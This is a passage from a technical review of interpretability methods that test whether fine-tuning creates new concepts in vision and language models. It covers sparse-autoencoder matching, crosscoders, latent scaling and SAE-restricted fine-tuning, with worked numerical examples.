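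The test is biased towards that conclusion because plain reweighting could look like new structure. If LoRA reduces a latent's activation from 4 to 2, the difference is $-2$ times the latent's direction. A sparse autoencoder can only add positive amounts of its directions, so it can't use that latent to express the reduction. It also adds its learned offset to every reconstruction, even though any offset common to both models cancels out in the difference.

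K also compared the directions in the two kinds of dictionary. On average, a new latent's best match among the old ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.071. The best of 16,384 random matches in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.067, so the new latents resemble the old ones hardly more than random directions would. K contrasts 0.071 with an expected value near 0 for random directions, but that value is for a single random pair.

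This low similarity could mean that LoRA's changes are new. It could also mean that training barely moved most of the new latents from their random starting points, since only 10 to 42 of the 16,384 were active on an average token. Comparing only the latents that are often active would help distinguish these explanations. A fairer test of the original dictionary would encode the adapted and original activations separately and compare the resulting latents, as both CLIP studies did.

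## Telling a new concept from an old one in a new direction

The original dictionary fitted CLIP poorly after full fine-tuning, but a poor fit doesn't show what became of any particular concept. Suppose the original model has a latent for pointed petals, and after fine-tuning this latent no longer responds to proteas. At least four things could have happened:

- The adapted model no longer represents pointed petals.
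- It still represents them, but along a rotated direction.
- The concept has split, so that one direction now carries pointed petals on large flower heads and another carries them on small ones.
- The concept has merged with another, so that a single direction now carries both pointed petals and woolly centres.

Invented numbers can show how each case would look through the original dictionary. Suppose a latent's activation is the signal along its direction minus 0.4, with negative results set to zero. A concept of strength 1 then gives an activation of 0.6. If the concept's direction rotates by 70 degrees, the signal drops to 0.34, so the activation is zero even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before. If the concept splits into two directions, each 45 degrees from the old one, each activates the old latent at only 0.31. If two concepts at right angles merge into the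 direction halfway between them, a photograph that shows only one of them, such as pointed petals, activates both old latents at 0.31.

Rotation can look like suppression, splitting can look like reweighting, and merging can look like recruitment. Distinguishing them requires a dictionary that fits the adapted model and a way to decide which of its latents correspond to the old latents.

### Matching latents by the images that activate them

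One way to tell them apart is to train a separate dictionary on each model and compare latents by their activation profiles instead of their directions. A latent's activation profile is the list of its activations on a fixed set of images. If a latent in the adapted model's dictionary responds to the same images as the old petal latent, it probably carries the same concept, even if its direction is different.

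Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used such profiles to follow a small vision transformer as it learned ImageNet. This was training from scratch, not adaptation, and they leave fine-tuning to future work. The matching problem is the same, though. They trained a dictionary of 960 latents on the class token at each layer and checkpoint, then scored each latent $k$ from a reference dictionary $A$ against another layer or checkpoint $B$ in two ways:

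$$s_{\text{fixed}}(k) = \rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\big), \qquad s_{\text{indep}}(k) = \max_j\, \rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_j^{B}\big).$$

Here $z_k^A$ is the latent's original profile, $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ is its profile when dictionary $A$ runs unchanged on the activations from $B$, and $z_j^B$ is the profile of latent $j$ in the dictionary trained on $B$. The correlation $\rho$ is Spearman's, which compares how the two profiles rank the images, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

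Järve and colleagues take the larger of the two scores as their final measure. That suits their aim of finding out whether a feature persists in any form, but telling a new concept from an old one in a new direction requires both scores. A low fixed score with a high independent score suggests that the concept has rotated. If both are low, the concept may have disappeared, split or merged, or the second dictionary may have failed to learn it.

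When a latent splits or two latents merge, the old and new latents match only partially. If a latent active on 1,000 of 50,000 images splits into two that each cover half of those images, each new latent correlates with the old one at about 0.70, ignoring differences in strength. Merging two latents that are active on separate sets of 1,000 images gives the same figure. Telling the cases apart requires checking matches in both directions, because a split leaves two new latents matching one old one, while a merger leaves two old latents matching one new one.

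Training on class labels may merge existing concepts. A direction for "protea" that replaces separate directions for petals and centres would be an efficient way to classify flowers. In the dictionaries Järve and colleagues compared, about 8% of active latents were specific to a single class after the first epoch and 33% after the last. But their model was trained from scratch, so the trend may be much weaker in a pretrained encoder.

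Latents for different concepts can also have matching profiles. Photographs of proteas usually show both the petals and the centre, so latents for these two parts could have nearly the same profile across whole images. Comparing activations patch by patch would help, but Järve and colleagues used only the class token. Their dictionaries also keep an average of 32 of the 960 latents active, so a typical latent is zero on about 97% of images. They acknowledge that these ties can distort the correlation. They also count a latent as present wherever its score exceeds half of its second-highest score anywhere, so a latent whose best matches are all poor can still count as persistent.

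The study also found that features often moved to earlier layers during training, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. No more than about 4% of latents ever moved to deeper layers. If adaptation moves concepts between layers in this way, a concept that disappears from a dictionary at layer 11 could simply have moved to another layer, and a comparison at one layer would miss this.

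### Differences that come from training the dictionary

Two dictionaries trained on the same model don't contain the same latents, as the mismatches in *Beyond SAEs* showed. The random starting point affects how training divides activations into directions.

Further evidence comes from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) that dictionaries trained from a random start had directions largely uncorrelated with those of an existing dictionary. This is weaker evidence of instability than it sounds, because they may have compared latents by position in the dictionary, as they do in their main analysis. If so, the correlation would be near zero even if both dictionaries had learned the same directions in a different order.

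In a more informative follow-up from the same group, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) trained two dictionaries with the same data and settings, one starting from an existing language dictionary and the other from random values. They looked in each for latents that the model uses for spatial relations such as "above" and "behind". Removing those from the first dictionary lowered accuracy on spatial questions by about 10 points on average. Removing the top ten from the second changed it by only 0.2 points, because all ten lay in one early layer and were active on every test example. The two dictionaries evidently led to very different latents, but the rules for selecting them also differed, because only the first dictionary had an original to compare with.

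A same-model baseline deals with much of this problem. Let $U(A, B)$ be the share of latents in dictionary $A$ that have no match above some threshold in dictionary $B$. Training two dictionaries on the original model, from different random starts, and one on the adapted model allows the comparison

$$\text{excess mismatch} = U(A_{\text{orig}}, B_{\text{adapted}}) - U(A_{\text{orig}}, A'_{\text{orig}}).$$

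In an invented example, 35% of latents have no match in the adapted model and 28% have none in the second dictionary for the original model. Adaptation would then account for about 7 points rather than 35. Several random starts would be needed to show that this gap is larger than the usual variation. Even then, the baseline would estimate how many latents changed without identifying which ones. Lim and colleagues' second dictionary for MaPLe had no such baseline.

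### Retraining the original dictionary

Stage-wise model diffing avoids the random start. Researchers take the original dictionary and continue training it on activations from the adapted model. Latent 500 begins as the old latent 500, so they can compare its direction before and after:

$$c_k = \cos\big(d_k^{\text{orig}},\, d_k^{\text{retrained}}\big).$$

A value near 1 means the latent kept its direction, while a low value means its direction had to change to fit the adapted model.

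Naghashyar and colleagues applied this to LLaVA-MORE, which joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A small trained network, the projector, converts the image encoder's output into tokens that the language model processes alongside a question. The dictionaries are for the language model, so the study measures how a text model adapts to visual input, not whether the latents of CLIP's image encoder change.

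They started from published dictionaries for the text-only model and continued training them on 50,000 question-image pairs from VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. The table gives the average FVU across layers on held-out data.

| Tokens used for training | Starting point | Millions of tokens | Mean FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Original dictionary | 3.2 | 0.005 |
| Image only | Original dictionary | 28.4 | 0.037 |
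| Both | Original dictionary | 31.6 | 0.032 |
| Both | Random | 31.6 | 0.050 |

On text tokens, the retrained dictionaries reached a very low error with about a tenth of the data, and most directions stayed close to the originals. On image tokens, the directions rotated a great deal in the early layers, where the projector's output differs most from anything the text model had processed. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore used the text-only dictionaries. This makes the directions easier to compare but leaves out the image tokens, which are the most likely to need new directions, although text tokens can still receive visual information through self-attention.

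To select adapted latents, they combined two criteria. A latent's cosine $c_k$ had to be in the lowest 25%, and its mean squared activation during visual question answering had to exceed a small threshold:

$$E_k = \mathbb{E}\big[h_k^2\big] > \epsilon.$$

About 5% of latents met both criteria. The first criterion always selects a quarter of the latents, however little they have turned, and the second keeps only those in that quarter that were active enough. The 5% therefore doesn't measure what share of the model's concepts multimodal training changed.

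Batra and colleagues used the same rule on three models, which makes the effect of the cut-off easy to see.

| Model | Selected latents | Share of the most-rotated quarter that was active enough |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 5% | about 20% |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 20% | about 80% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 13% | about 52% |

The selected share differs fourfold between models because of the activity criterion, since the rotation criterion selects exactly 25% of latents in every model. A fixed cut-off on the cosine, such as 0.7, would let the number of rotated latents vary with the model.

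Measuring rotation also requires a control. Continuing to train the dictionary on questions about photographs changes the data as well as the model, and new data alone can turn a latent's direction. Retraining the original dictionary on the text-only model with the same questions would show how much rotation to expect without multimodal training. Conversely, a latent that never activates during retraining receives little or no training signal, so it keeps its old direction whether or not the model still uses it.

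A low cosine could mean that an old concept has a new direction or that a new concept has replaced it at the same position in the dictionary. For example, training may have turned the petal latent to follow the petals, or it may have reused that position for something else. This ambiguity is the hardest to resolve. Batra and colleagues report checking the correspondence between positions by matching latents across the full dictionaries. One can also compare the images or questions that activate an individual latent before and after training.

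The rotated latents do seem to matter for visual tasks. To remove a latent with direction $v$ (scaled to length 1), Naghashyar and colleagues subtracted from each text-token vector $y$ its component along that direction:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top} v)\, v.$$

Removing one of the top spatial latents lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points on questions about its spatial relation, but by less than one point on general questions. Batra and colleagues found that this precision came partly from how they selected the latents. When they selected PaliGemma 2 latents only by how much more often the latents were active on spatial questions, removing them also lowered accuracy on general questions by about 26 points. When they used all the criteria, including rotation, the drop was 0.1 points.

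That still doesn't make the latents new. In another test, Batra and colleagues removed ten spatial directions from PaliGemma 2 before and after its final stage of instruction tuning. The removals lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points before that stage and 12.3 points after it. They interpret this as evidence that multimodal training introduced the spatial behaviour. But eight of the ten removals already lowered accuracy in the earlier model, and removing the "ahead of" direction lowered it by 10.26 points in both. For most of these directions, the final stage seems to have strengthened the model's use of something already present rather than created a new concept. The earlier model had already received some multimodal training, so the test can't show what the original language model contained.

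### Crosscoders

Both of the previous methods train dictionaries one at a time. A crosscoder learns from the two models together. For each input $x$, it computes one set of activations $f_j(x)$ and uses a separate direction in each model to reconstruct both:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{orig}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{orig}} + b^{\text{orig}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}.$$

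A rotated concept isn't a problem here, because $d_j^{\text{orig}}$ and $d_j^{\text{new}}$ can point in different directions while sharing one activation. If only the adapted model has the concept, the original model has no use for the latent and its direction should shrink to zero length. The usual test for a new concept therefore compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{orig}} \rVert\big)}\right).$$

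A value of 1 means the latent is exclusive to the adapted model, 0 means it is exclusive to the original, and about 0.5 means the two models share it.

Unfortunately, the length of a direction also depends on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined the standard penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

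$$f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{orig}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert\big),$$

and identified two ways in which it can produce false "new" latents.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Imagine a concept that is present with strength $a$ in a model. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, and the crosscoder reconstructs the concept with strength $r$, it has to minimise $(a - r)^2 + \lambda r$. The best choice is

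$$r = \max\big(0,\; a - \lambda/2\big).$$

If a concept has strength 0.2 in the original model and 1 in the adapted model, then with $\lambda = 0.4$ its reconstructed strengths are 0 and 0.8. The crosscoder then classifies the concept as exclusive to the adapted model, even though adaptation only reweighted an existing concept, making it five times stronger.

The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which one concept appears as two exclusive latents, one for each model. The concept then seems to have been lost from the original model and newly created in the adapted one. This can happen because the penalty is the same either way. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 and activation $f$ adds $2f$ to the penalty, and two exclusive latents with the same length and activation add $f + f$. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions.

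To detect both artefacts, they introduced latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new latent and asks what multiple of its contribution would best explain the original model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{orig}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{orig}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{orig}}}{\beta_j^{\text{new}}}.$$

The second multiple, $\beta_j^{\text{new}}$, comes from the same calculation on the adapted model. If the ratio of the first multiple to the second is near 0, this supports the claim that the concept is new. A ratio near 1 means that the concept is equally present in both models. Running the calculation separately on the original model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows which artefact made an old concept look new. Decoupled concepts appear in the reconstruction, because other latents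 express them, and shrunken concepts appear in the error.

The method can miss a concept that the original model already had, because it tests for the concept only along the adapted model's direction $d_j^{\text{new}}$. If the original model represented the concept at right angles to that direction, the ratio could be close to zero.

Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B language model before and after chat training. A crosscoder with the standard penalty classified 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the scaling test. The researchers then used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps the largest activations across a batch instead of penalising lengths. This removes the pressure that shrinks weak directions, and a duplicated concept uses two of the limited number of activations the crosscoder keeps. Most of the latents this crosscoder classified as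 exclusive passed the test.

To check whether these latents account for the chat model's behaviour, they added the latents' contributions to the original model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predicted words were from the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ reduced this distance by 50% at the start of responses, compared with 6% for the other half. With the standard penalty, the latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ did no better than the rest, so whether the lengths are informative depends on the training method.

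Even a good crosscoder can't separate a new concept from an old one that has become active on new inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. The woolly-texture latent described earlier was active on sheep before adaptation and became active on flowers afterwards. A crosscoder latent has the same activation for both models, so a single latent can't represent this change. The crosscoder might instead learn a shared latent for woolly sheep and an exclusive one for woolly flowers. Comparing the exclusive latent's direction with those of the shared latents would reveal the duplication if adaptation hadn't also rotated the concept's direction.

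### The opposite bias, towards shared latents

Other work suggests that crosscoders can also miss real differences. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models with different architectures, each trained from scratch. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosine similarity near zero. $\Delta_j$ compares only the lengths of the directions, so two unrelated directions of equal length count as shared.

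They conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common. But independently trained models don't share a set of axes, so the same concept could easily point in unrelated directions in each. A near-zero cosine is much stronger evidence that the concepts differ when one model is fine-tuned from the other, because the fine-tuned model starts with the original's directions.

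*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) provides better evidence, using artificial data in which the true concepts were known. Crosscoders learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. Training favours shared latents because they reduce the error for both models at once. When the paper compared two real language models, even the most one-sided latents of the standard crosscoder had decoder vectors of nonzero length in the other model.

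Their dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model. With $I_A$ and $I_B$ for the reserved sets and $I_S$ for the shared set, the reconstruction error is

$$\big\lVert h^A - \hat{h}^A_{I_A \cup I_S} \big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert h^B - \hat{h}^B_{I_B \cup I_S} \big\rVert^2,$$

where the subscripts show which latents each reconstruction may use. A latent in $I_A$ can't contribute to model $B$, so nothing pushes it to become shared. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade-off for safety audits, where overlooking a difference is worse than investigating a false alarm.

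Reserving crosscoder latents for model-specific concepts is a poor way to count new concepts. The researcher decides in advance how many latents to reserve, 5% in one version, so the size of the reserved set isn't evidence of how much the models differ. Given two copies of the same model, the crosscoder could fill the reserved latents with duplicates of shared concepts. The 25% cut-off for rotation also fixes part of the answer before the analysis begins.

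Light adaptation poses a different difficulty. If the change is small and affects few inputs, it adds little to the total reconstruction error, and a crosscoder with a limited number of active latents will spend them on common shared concepts. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training some latents specifically on the difference between the two models' activations:

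$$L_{\Delta} = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{orig}}\big) - \sum_{j \notin I_S} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\big) \Big\rVert^2.$$

Shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, still help reconstruct each model's activations but can't explain the difference between the models. The remaining 80% have their own, smaller limit on how many can be active. This design makes small changes easier to find, whatever their cause. If adaptation only raises the activation of the petal latent from 4 to 5, a non-shared latent has to account for a one-unit difference along an existing direction. A delta-crosscoder is therefore suited to finding what changed, but its non-shared latents may still represent old concepts.

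Kassem and colleagues also run a check that bears on novelty. They add a latent's direction to the original model's activations and observe whether that model's behaviour changes in the same way as the fine-tuned model's. If it does, the original model could already use that direction. A comparable test for CLIP would be to add a candidate direction to the original encoder's activations and check whether the predicted class changes, using random directions of the same length as a control.

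All these crosscoder experiments compared language models. The method only needs pairs of activation vectors for the same input, which two versions of an image encoder can provide. But the results don't show how common each artefact would be in a vision model, which probably depends on how much adaptation stretches existing directions.

### Shifting the original concepts

A simpler approach is to test whether the original concepts can be moved onto the adapted ones. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA on image descriptions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. They recorded the language model's activations for a chosen word, such as "bus", grouped them into clusters with the K-means algorithm, and treated each cluster's mean as a concept. These concepts are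 coarser than the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because K-means assigns each activation to a single cluster, while a sparse autoencoder represents it as a sum of several directions.

For each original concept $u_k$, they took the set $A_k$ of samples assigned to it and averaged the change in their activations, from $a_m$ before fine-tuning to $b_m$ after. They then added this shift vector to the concept:

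$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m), \qquad u_k^{\text{shifted}} = u_k + \alpha\, \Delta_k.$$

To measure how concepts changed, Khayatan and colleagues paired each original concept with the closest concept in the fine-tuned model and compared the words most associated with each. Some concepts were only refined, for example by gaining words for places. Others, which they describe as emerging or disappearing, had few words in common with their closest match. Sometimes several original concepts had the same closest match. This could mean they merged, but nearest-neighbour matching can also produce such overlaps by accident.

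Khayatan and colleagues report that shifting the original concepts reconstructs most of the fine-tuned ones. It is tempting to read this as proof that the concepts already existed, but the algebra doesn't support that. In K-means, $u_k$ is the mean of the original activations in its cluster. With their default setting of $\alpha = 1$, the original activations cancel out:

$$u_k^{\text{shifted}} = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} a_m + \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m) = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} b_m.$$

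The shifted concept is the mean of the fine-tuned activations for the same samples, so if fine-tuning added a new direction to every sample in the cluster, the shift vector would contain that direction and the recovery would still succeed. Successful recovery shows that fine-tuning largely kept samples in the same groups. This is evidence against splitting and merging, but it can't distinguish a rotated concept from a new one that applies to the same images.

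### Which method answers which question

None of these methods directly tests whether the original encoder already had the information that a new latent carries. A regression would. Take a latent $j$ from a dictionary trained on the adapted model, and try to predict its activation $h_j^{\text{new}}$ from the original model's activations $v$ on the same photographs:

$$\min_{w,\,c} \sum_i \big(h_j^{\text{new}}(x_i) - w \cdot v(x_i) - c\big)^2.$$

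If the original model's activations accurately predict a latent in the adapted model, on photographs that weren't used to fit the prediction, they already contained the information, and adaptation at most moved or strengthened it. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a related technique called model stitching, which fits a linear map from all of one model's activations to the other's. Fitting each latent separately is safer for detecting new concepts, because a rare but important latent contributes very little to the overall error of a stitching map.

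| Question | Suitable test | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does an old latent respond to the same images as before? | Apply the original dictionary unchanged | A weaker response may come from rotation or splitting |
| Does a concept that seems lost survive in another direction? | Match the activation profiles of independent dictionaries, with a same-model baseline | Concepts that appear in the same photographs have similar profiles |
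| How far did a latent's direction turn? | Retrain the original dictionary on the adapted model, and on the original model as a control | The latent may now stand for a different concept |
| Which latents does only the adapted model use? | Train a BatchTopK crosscoder and apply latent scaling | An old concept that is active on new images can look exclusive |
| Did fine-tuning keep the same samples grouped together? | Shift the original concepts and compare them with the adapted ones | A new direction may have been added to a whole group |
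| Did the original activations already contain the information? | Predict the new latent from the original activations | A linear prediction misses information in a non-linear form |

A failed prediction would be the best evidence that adaptation had created something new at that layer. Repeating the regression with the original model's earlier layers would then show whether they contained the information. If they did, the original encoder discarded it before that layer, and adaptation only preserved it.

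## Fine-tuning restricted to existing concepts

Researchers can discourage new concepts during fine-tuning and measure how much this lowers accuracy, instead of fine-tuning a model freely and then working out which of its concepts are new. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* proposes SAE-FT, which does roughly this by pushing CLIP's image encoder to keep using the latents that were already active on each photograph.

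The restricted models did at least as well as normally fine-tuned ones on every dataset where Morelli and colleagues compared them, so existing concepts seem to be enough for these tasks. But penalising all changes to the image vectors, without any dictionary, worked almost as well. Neither result shows what unrestricted fine-tuning does.

### How the restriction works

Training takes four steps:

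1. Run the original encoder on all the training photographs and train a dictionary on the resulting image vectors. This step uses no labels.
2. Freeze the original encoder and the dictionary, and make a copy of the encoder to fine-tune.
3. For each batch of photographs, compute the image vectors from both encoders ($z$ from the original and $z'$ from the copy) and the latent activations for each ($s$ and $s'$).
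4. Update the copy and a linear classifier to reduce the classification error plus two penalties.

The finished model needs neither the dictionary nor the original encoder. On ImageNet, the extra work adds about 5% to the computing time.

One penalty applies to changes that the dictionary doesn't describe:

$$L_{\text{resid}} = \big\lVert (z' - z) - W_{\text{dec}}(s' - s) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

This penalty is the squared length of $e' - e$, the change in the remainder of the score formula. Changes are limited by the 16 latents that the autoencoder may use per image, although Morelli and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping changes within the span of the dictionary. It also discourages changes to whatever the dictionary missed in the original vectors, so the model can't easily strengthen an old concept that has no latent.

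The other penalty applies to latents that were silent on the same photograph in the original model. With $p$ for the number of latents in the dictionary, it is

$$L_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k:\, s_k = 0} |s'_k|.$$

This penalty applies when fine-tuning activates a previously silent latent, but not when it reweights an active one. It has no term for suppression but limits that too, because a Top-K autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents active, so each one that drops out is replaced by a previously silent latent, which is penalised.

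Suppose the autoencoder keeps three latents instead of 16. In the original model, pointed petals are at 4, green foliage at 2 and a thick stem at 1. After some training, the petals are at 5, the foliage is still at 2, and a woolly centre at 1.5 has replaced the stem in the top three. The stronger petals add nothing to the penalty, but the woolly centre adds 1.5 (before scaling). If training weakens the woolly centre until it is below the stem, the stem returns to the top three and the penalty falls to zero.

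This discourages changes in which latents are active, but the model can still activate an inactive one if the improvement in classification outweighs the penalty. Neither penalty restricts the classifier, so the model can remap existing concepts without being penalized.

### How much of the gain survives

The table compares SAE-FT with the original model, standard fine-tuning and the L2 penalty on changes to the image vectors, all using a ViT-B/16 encoder. The shifted ImageNet column averages four test sets: artistic renditions, sketches, photographs that earlier models got wrong, and newly collected ordinary photographs. iWildCam contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, and FMoW contains satellite images. Each has one test set similar to the training images and one that differs from them.

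| Method | ImageNet | Shifted ImageNet | iWildCam, similar / different | FMoW, similar / different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 47.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 40.2 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 48.1 / 34.7 | 69.2 / 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 49.6 / 38.1 | 69.2 / 42.8 |

The iWildCam figures are F1 scores averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The last FMoW figure is accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. All other figures are ordinary accuracies in per cent.

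Standard fine-tuning gained 13.0 points on ImageNet and SAE-FT gained 14.6, so the restriction doesn't seem to have reduced the gain. The 1.6-point advantage is less certain, because Morelli and colleagues took the standard fine-tuning results from another team's paper and the training may have differed.

On shifted versions of ImageNet, standard fine-tuning scored slightly below the original model on average, while SAE-FT scored 5.1 points above it. More than half of SAE-FT's average gain came from the newly collected photographs, where accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.9%. On artistic renditions, it rose only from 77.7% to 78.5%. SAE-FT therefore improved accuracy mainly on pictures that resemble the training set, and mostly avoided losing accuracy on unusual ones.

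The pattern holds for two other encoders. With the larger ViT-L/14, SAE-FT reached 86.5% on ImageNet and 76.0% on the shifted sets, while standard fine-tuning reached 84.7% and 65.2%. With SigLIP2, a newer image-and-text model from another family, SAE-FT reached 85.3% and 73.0%, while standard fine-tuning reached 82.8% and 60.5%.

iWildCam should be the hardest test of the four columns, because the original model could barely do the task. Yet SAE-FT raised the score from 8.7 to 49.6. The satellite result is also interesting, since satellite images were where MaPLe recruited the most latents. On FMoW, discouraging recruitment didn't reduce accuracy.

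Morelli and colleagues used only ImageNet to measure how well the penalty restricted the model to existing latents. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the model from recruiting many new latents on iWildCam or FMoW, where the task creates stronger pressure to change. Measuring feature overlap on these two datasets would show whether the gains came from existing latents.

### Changes within the restriction

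On ImageNet, the lock preserved the original features fairly well. Feature overlap with the original model was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the L2 penalty. An overlap of 0.78 means that about 12 or 14 of the 16 latents stayed active on an average photograph, depending on which of two possible definitions of overlap was used.

As with the L2 penalty, the remaining changes may be a mix of real recruitment and trivial swaps around the cut-off. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that latents can be unstable in language models too. Cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.96 for raw activations but fell as low as 0.557 for latent activations.

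Restricting fine-tuning more strictly to existing concepts might reduce accuracy somewhat. When Morelli and colleagues raised the overall penalty weight from 50 to 90, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. They don't report the overlap at each setting, so the effect of a complete restriction on accuracy is unknown.

SAE-FT also concentrated activation on fewer latents. The entropy of the activations fell from 2.63 to 2.36, while the L2 penalty left it at 2.60. If $q_k$ is the share of an image's total activation that latent $k$ receives, entropy is normally

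$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

Assuming that Morelli and colleagues used this definition, $e^H$ gives the equivalent number of equally active latents. It fell from about 14 to 11.

To check whether the model strengthened the right latents, they computed a measure called feature-task alignment. It averages the cosine similarity between each active latent's direction $d_k$ and the vector of the correct class $w_y$, and gives more weight to stronger latents:

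$$\mathrm{FTA} = \frac{\sum_k s_k \cos(d_k, w_y)}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

The average over ImageNet's test photographs was 0.058 for the original model, 0.071 with the L2 penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT.

The main example is a photograph of a pirate ship that the original model labels a schooner. The most active latent is associated with schooners, and the second most active with pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the two latents switch places and the model labels the photograph correctly, but the schooner latent is still active.

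For example, suppose the schooner and pirate-ship latents have cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.15 with the class "pirate ship". If the schooner latent's activation falls from 5 to 4 and the pirate-ship latent's rises from 4 to 5, the alignment rises from 0.094 to 0.106.

These results are good evidence that SAE-FT reweights latents, but the penalties were meant to produce reweighting. The pirate ship example can't show that fine-tuning without them would also reweight latents. The retrained classifier may also have helped correct the label. Testing the new image vector with the old class vectors would separate the classifier's effect from that of the changed image vector.

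Another weakness of feature-task alignment is that it leaves out the incorrect classes. A latent for sails could align equally well with "pirate ship" and "schooner", so strengthening it might raise the alignment without making the two classes easier to tell apart. SAE-FT raised the alignment about twice as much as the L2 penalty did, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 0.1 points higher.

There is better evidence that the changes inside the encoder are useful. Morelli and colleagues tested the ImageNet model on four other datasets of everyday objects, using CLIP's original text vectors in place of the retrained classifier. Average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. However, the L2 penalty produced the same average.

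### Whether the dictionary matters

The L2 penalty is the most important comparison because it treats every direction alike. It came within 0.1 points of SAE-FT on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-FT's gains over such penalties are marginal and its main benefit is finer control over what changes.

One alternative penalised the sum of absolute changes to the image vector, and scored 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.3% on the shifted sets. Another used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 16 directions along which the original vectors vary most, and discouraged changes outside them. It scored 82.6% and 64.5%. These 16 directions are the same for every photograph, and nothing in the method aligns them with readable concepts.

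The ImageNet experiments show that a small change to the image vectors is enough, but not that the change has to follow the dictionary. The strongest evidence for using the dictionary comes from iWildCam, where SAE-FT beat the L2 penalty by 1.5 points on images similar to the training images and by 3.4 points on different ones. The 3.4-point difference is uncertain because SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three training runs.

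The choice of dictionary affects the results much more than these small differences do. The table shows results for different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents. The last column is the average over the four shifted sets.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per image | ImageNet (%) | Shifted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 81.8 | 62.2 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 82.4 | 62.2 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 82.9 | 64.6 |
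| 4,096 | 16 | 81.6 | 62.4 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 82.6 | 60.7 |

All five versions beat standard fine-tuning on both measures, but four of them do clearly worse than the L2 penalty on the shifted sets. Morelli and colleagues tuned the penalty weights only for the default dictionary, so these gaps may be overstated. Still, doubling the dictionary size removes SAE-FT's advantage over the L2 penalty, which makes it hard to argue that SAE-FT protects the model's natural concepts.

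The dictionary also came from the target dataset's own training images. For iWildCam, "existing concepts" are therefore directions that help describe how the original encoder responds to wildlife camera images. These directions existed before fine-tuning, so this doesn't undermine the test. However, a general dictionary, such as the ImageNet one that Lim and colleagues applied to satellite pictures, might describe the task less well, and restricting fine-tuning to its concepts might reduce performance more.

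### Other methods that use latents

The nearest relative of SAE-FT addresses continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, train a new sparse autoencoder after each task, on the image vectors of stored examples. While the model learns later tasks, their method, SAGA, penalises

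$$\delta^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \delta,$$

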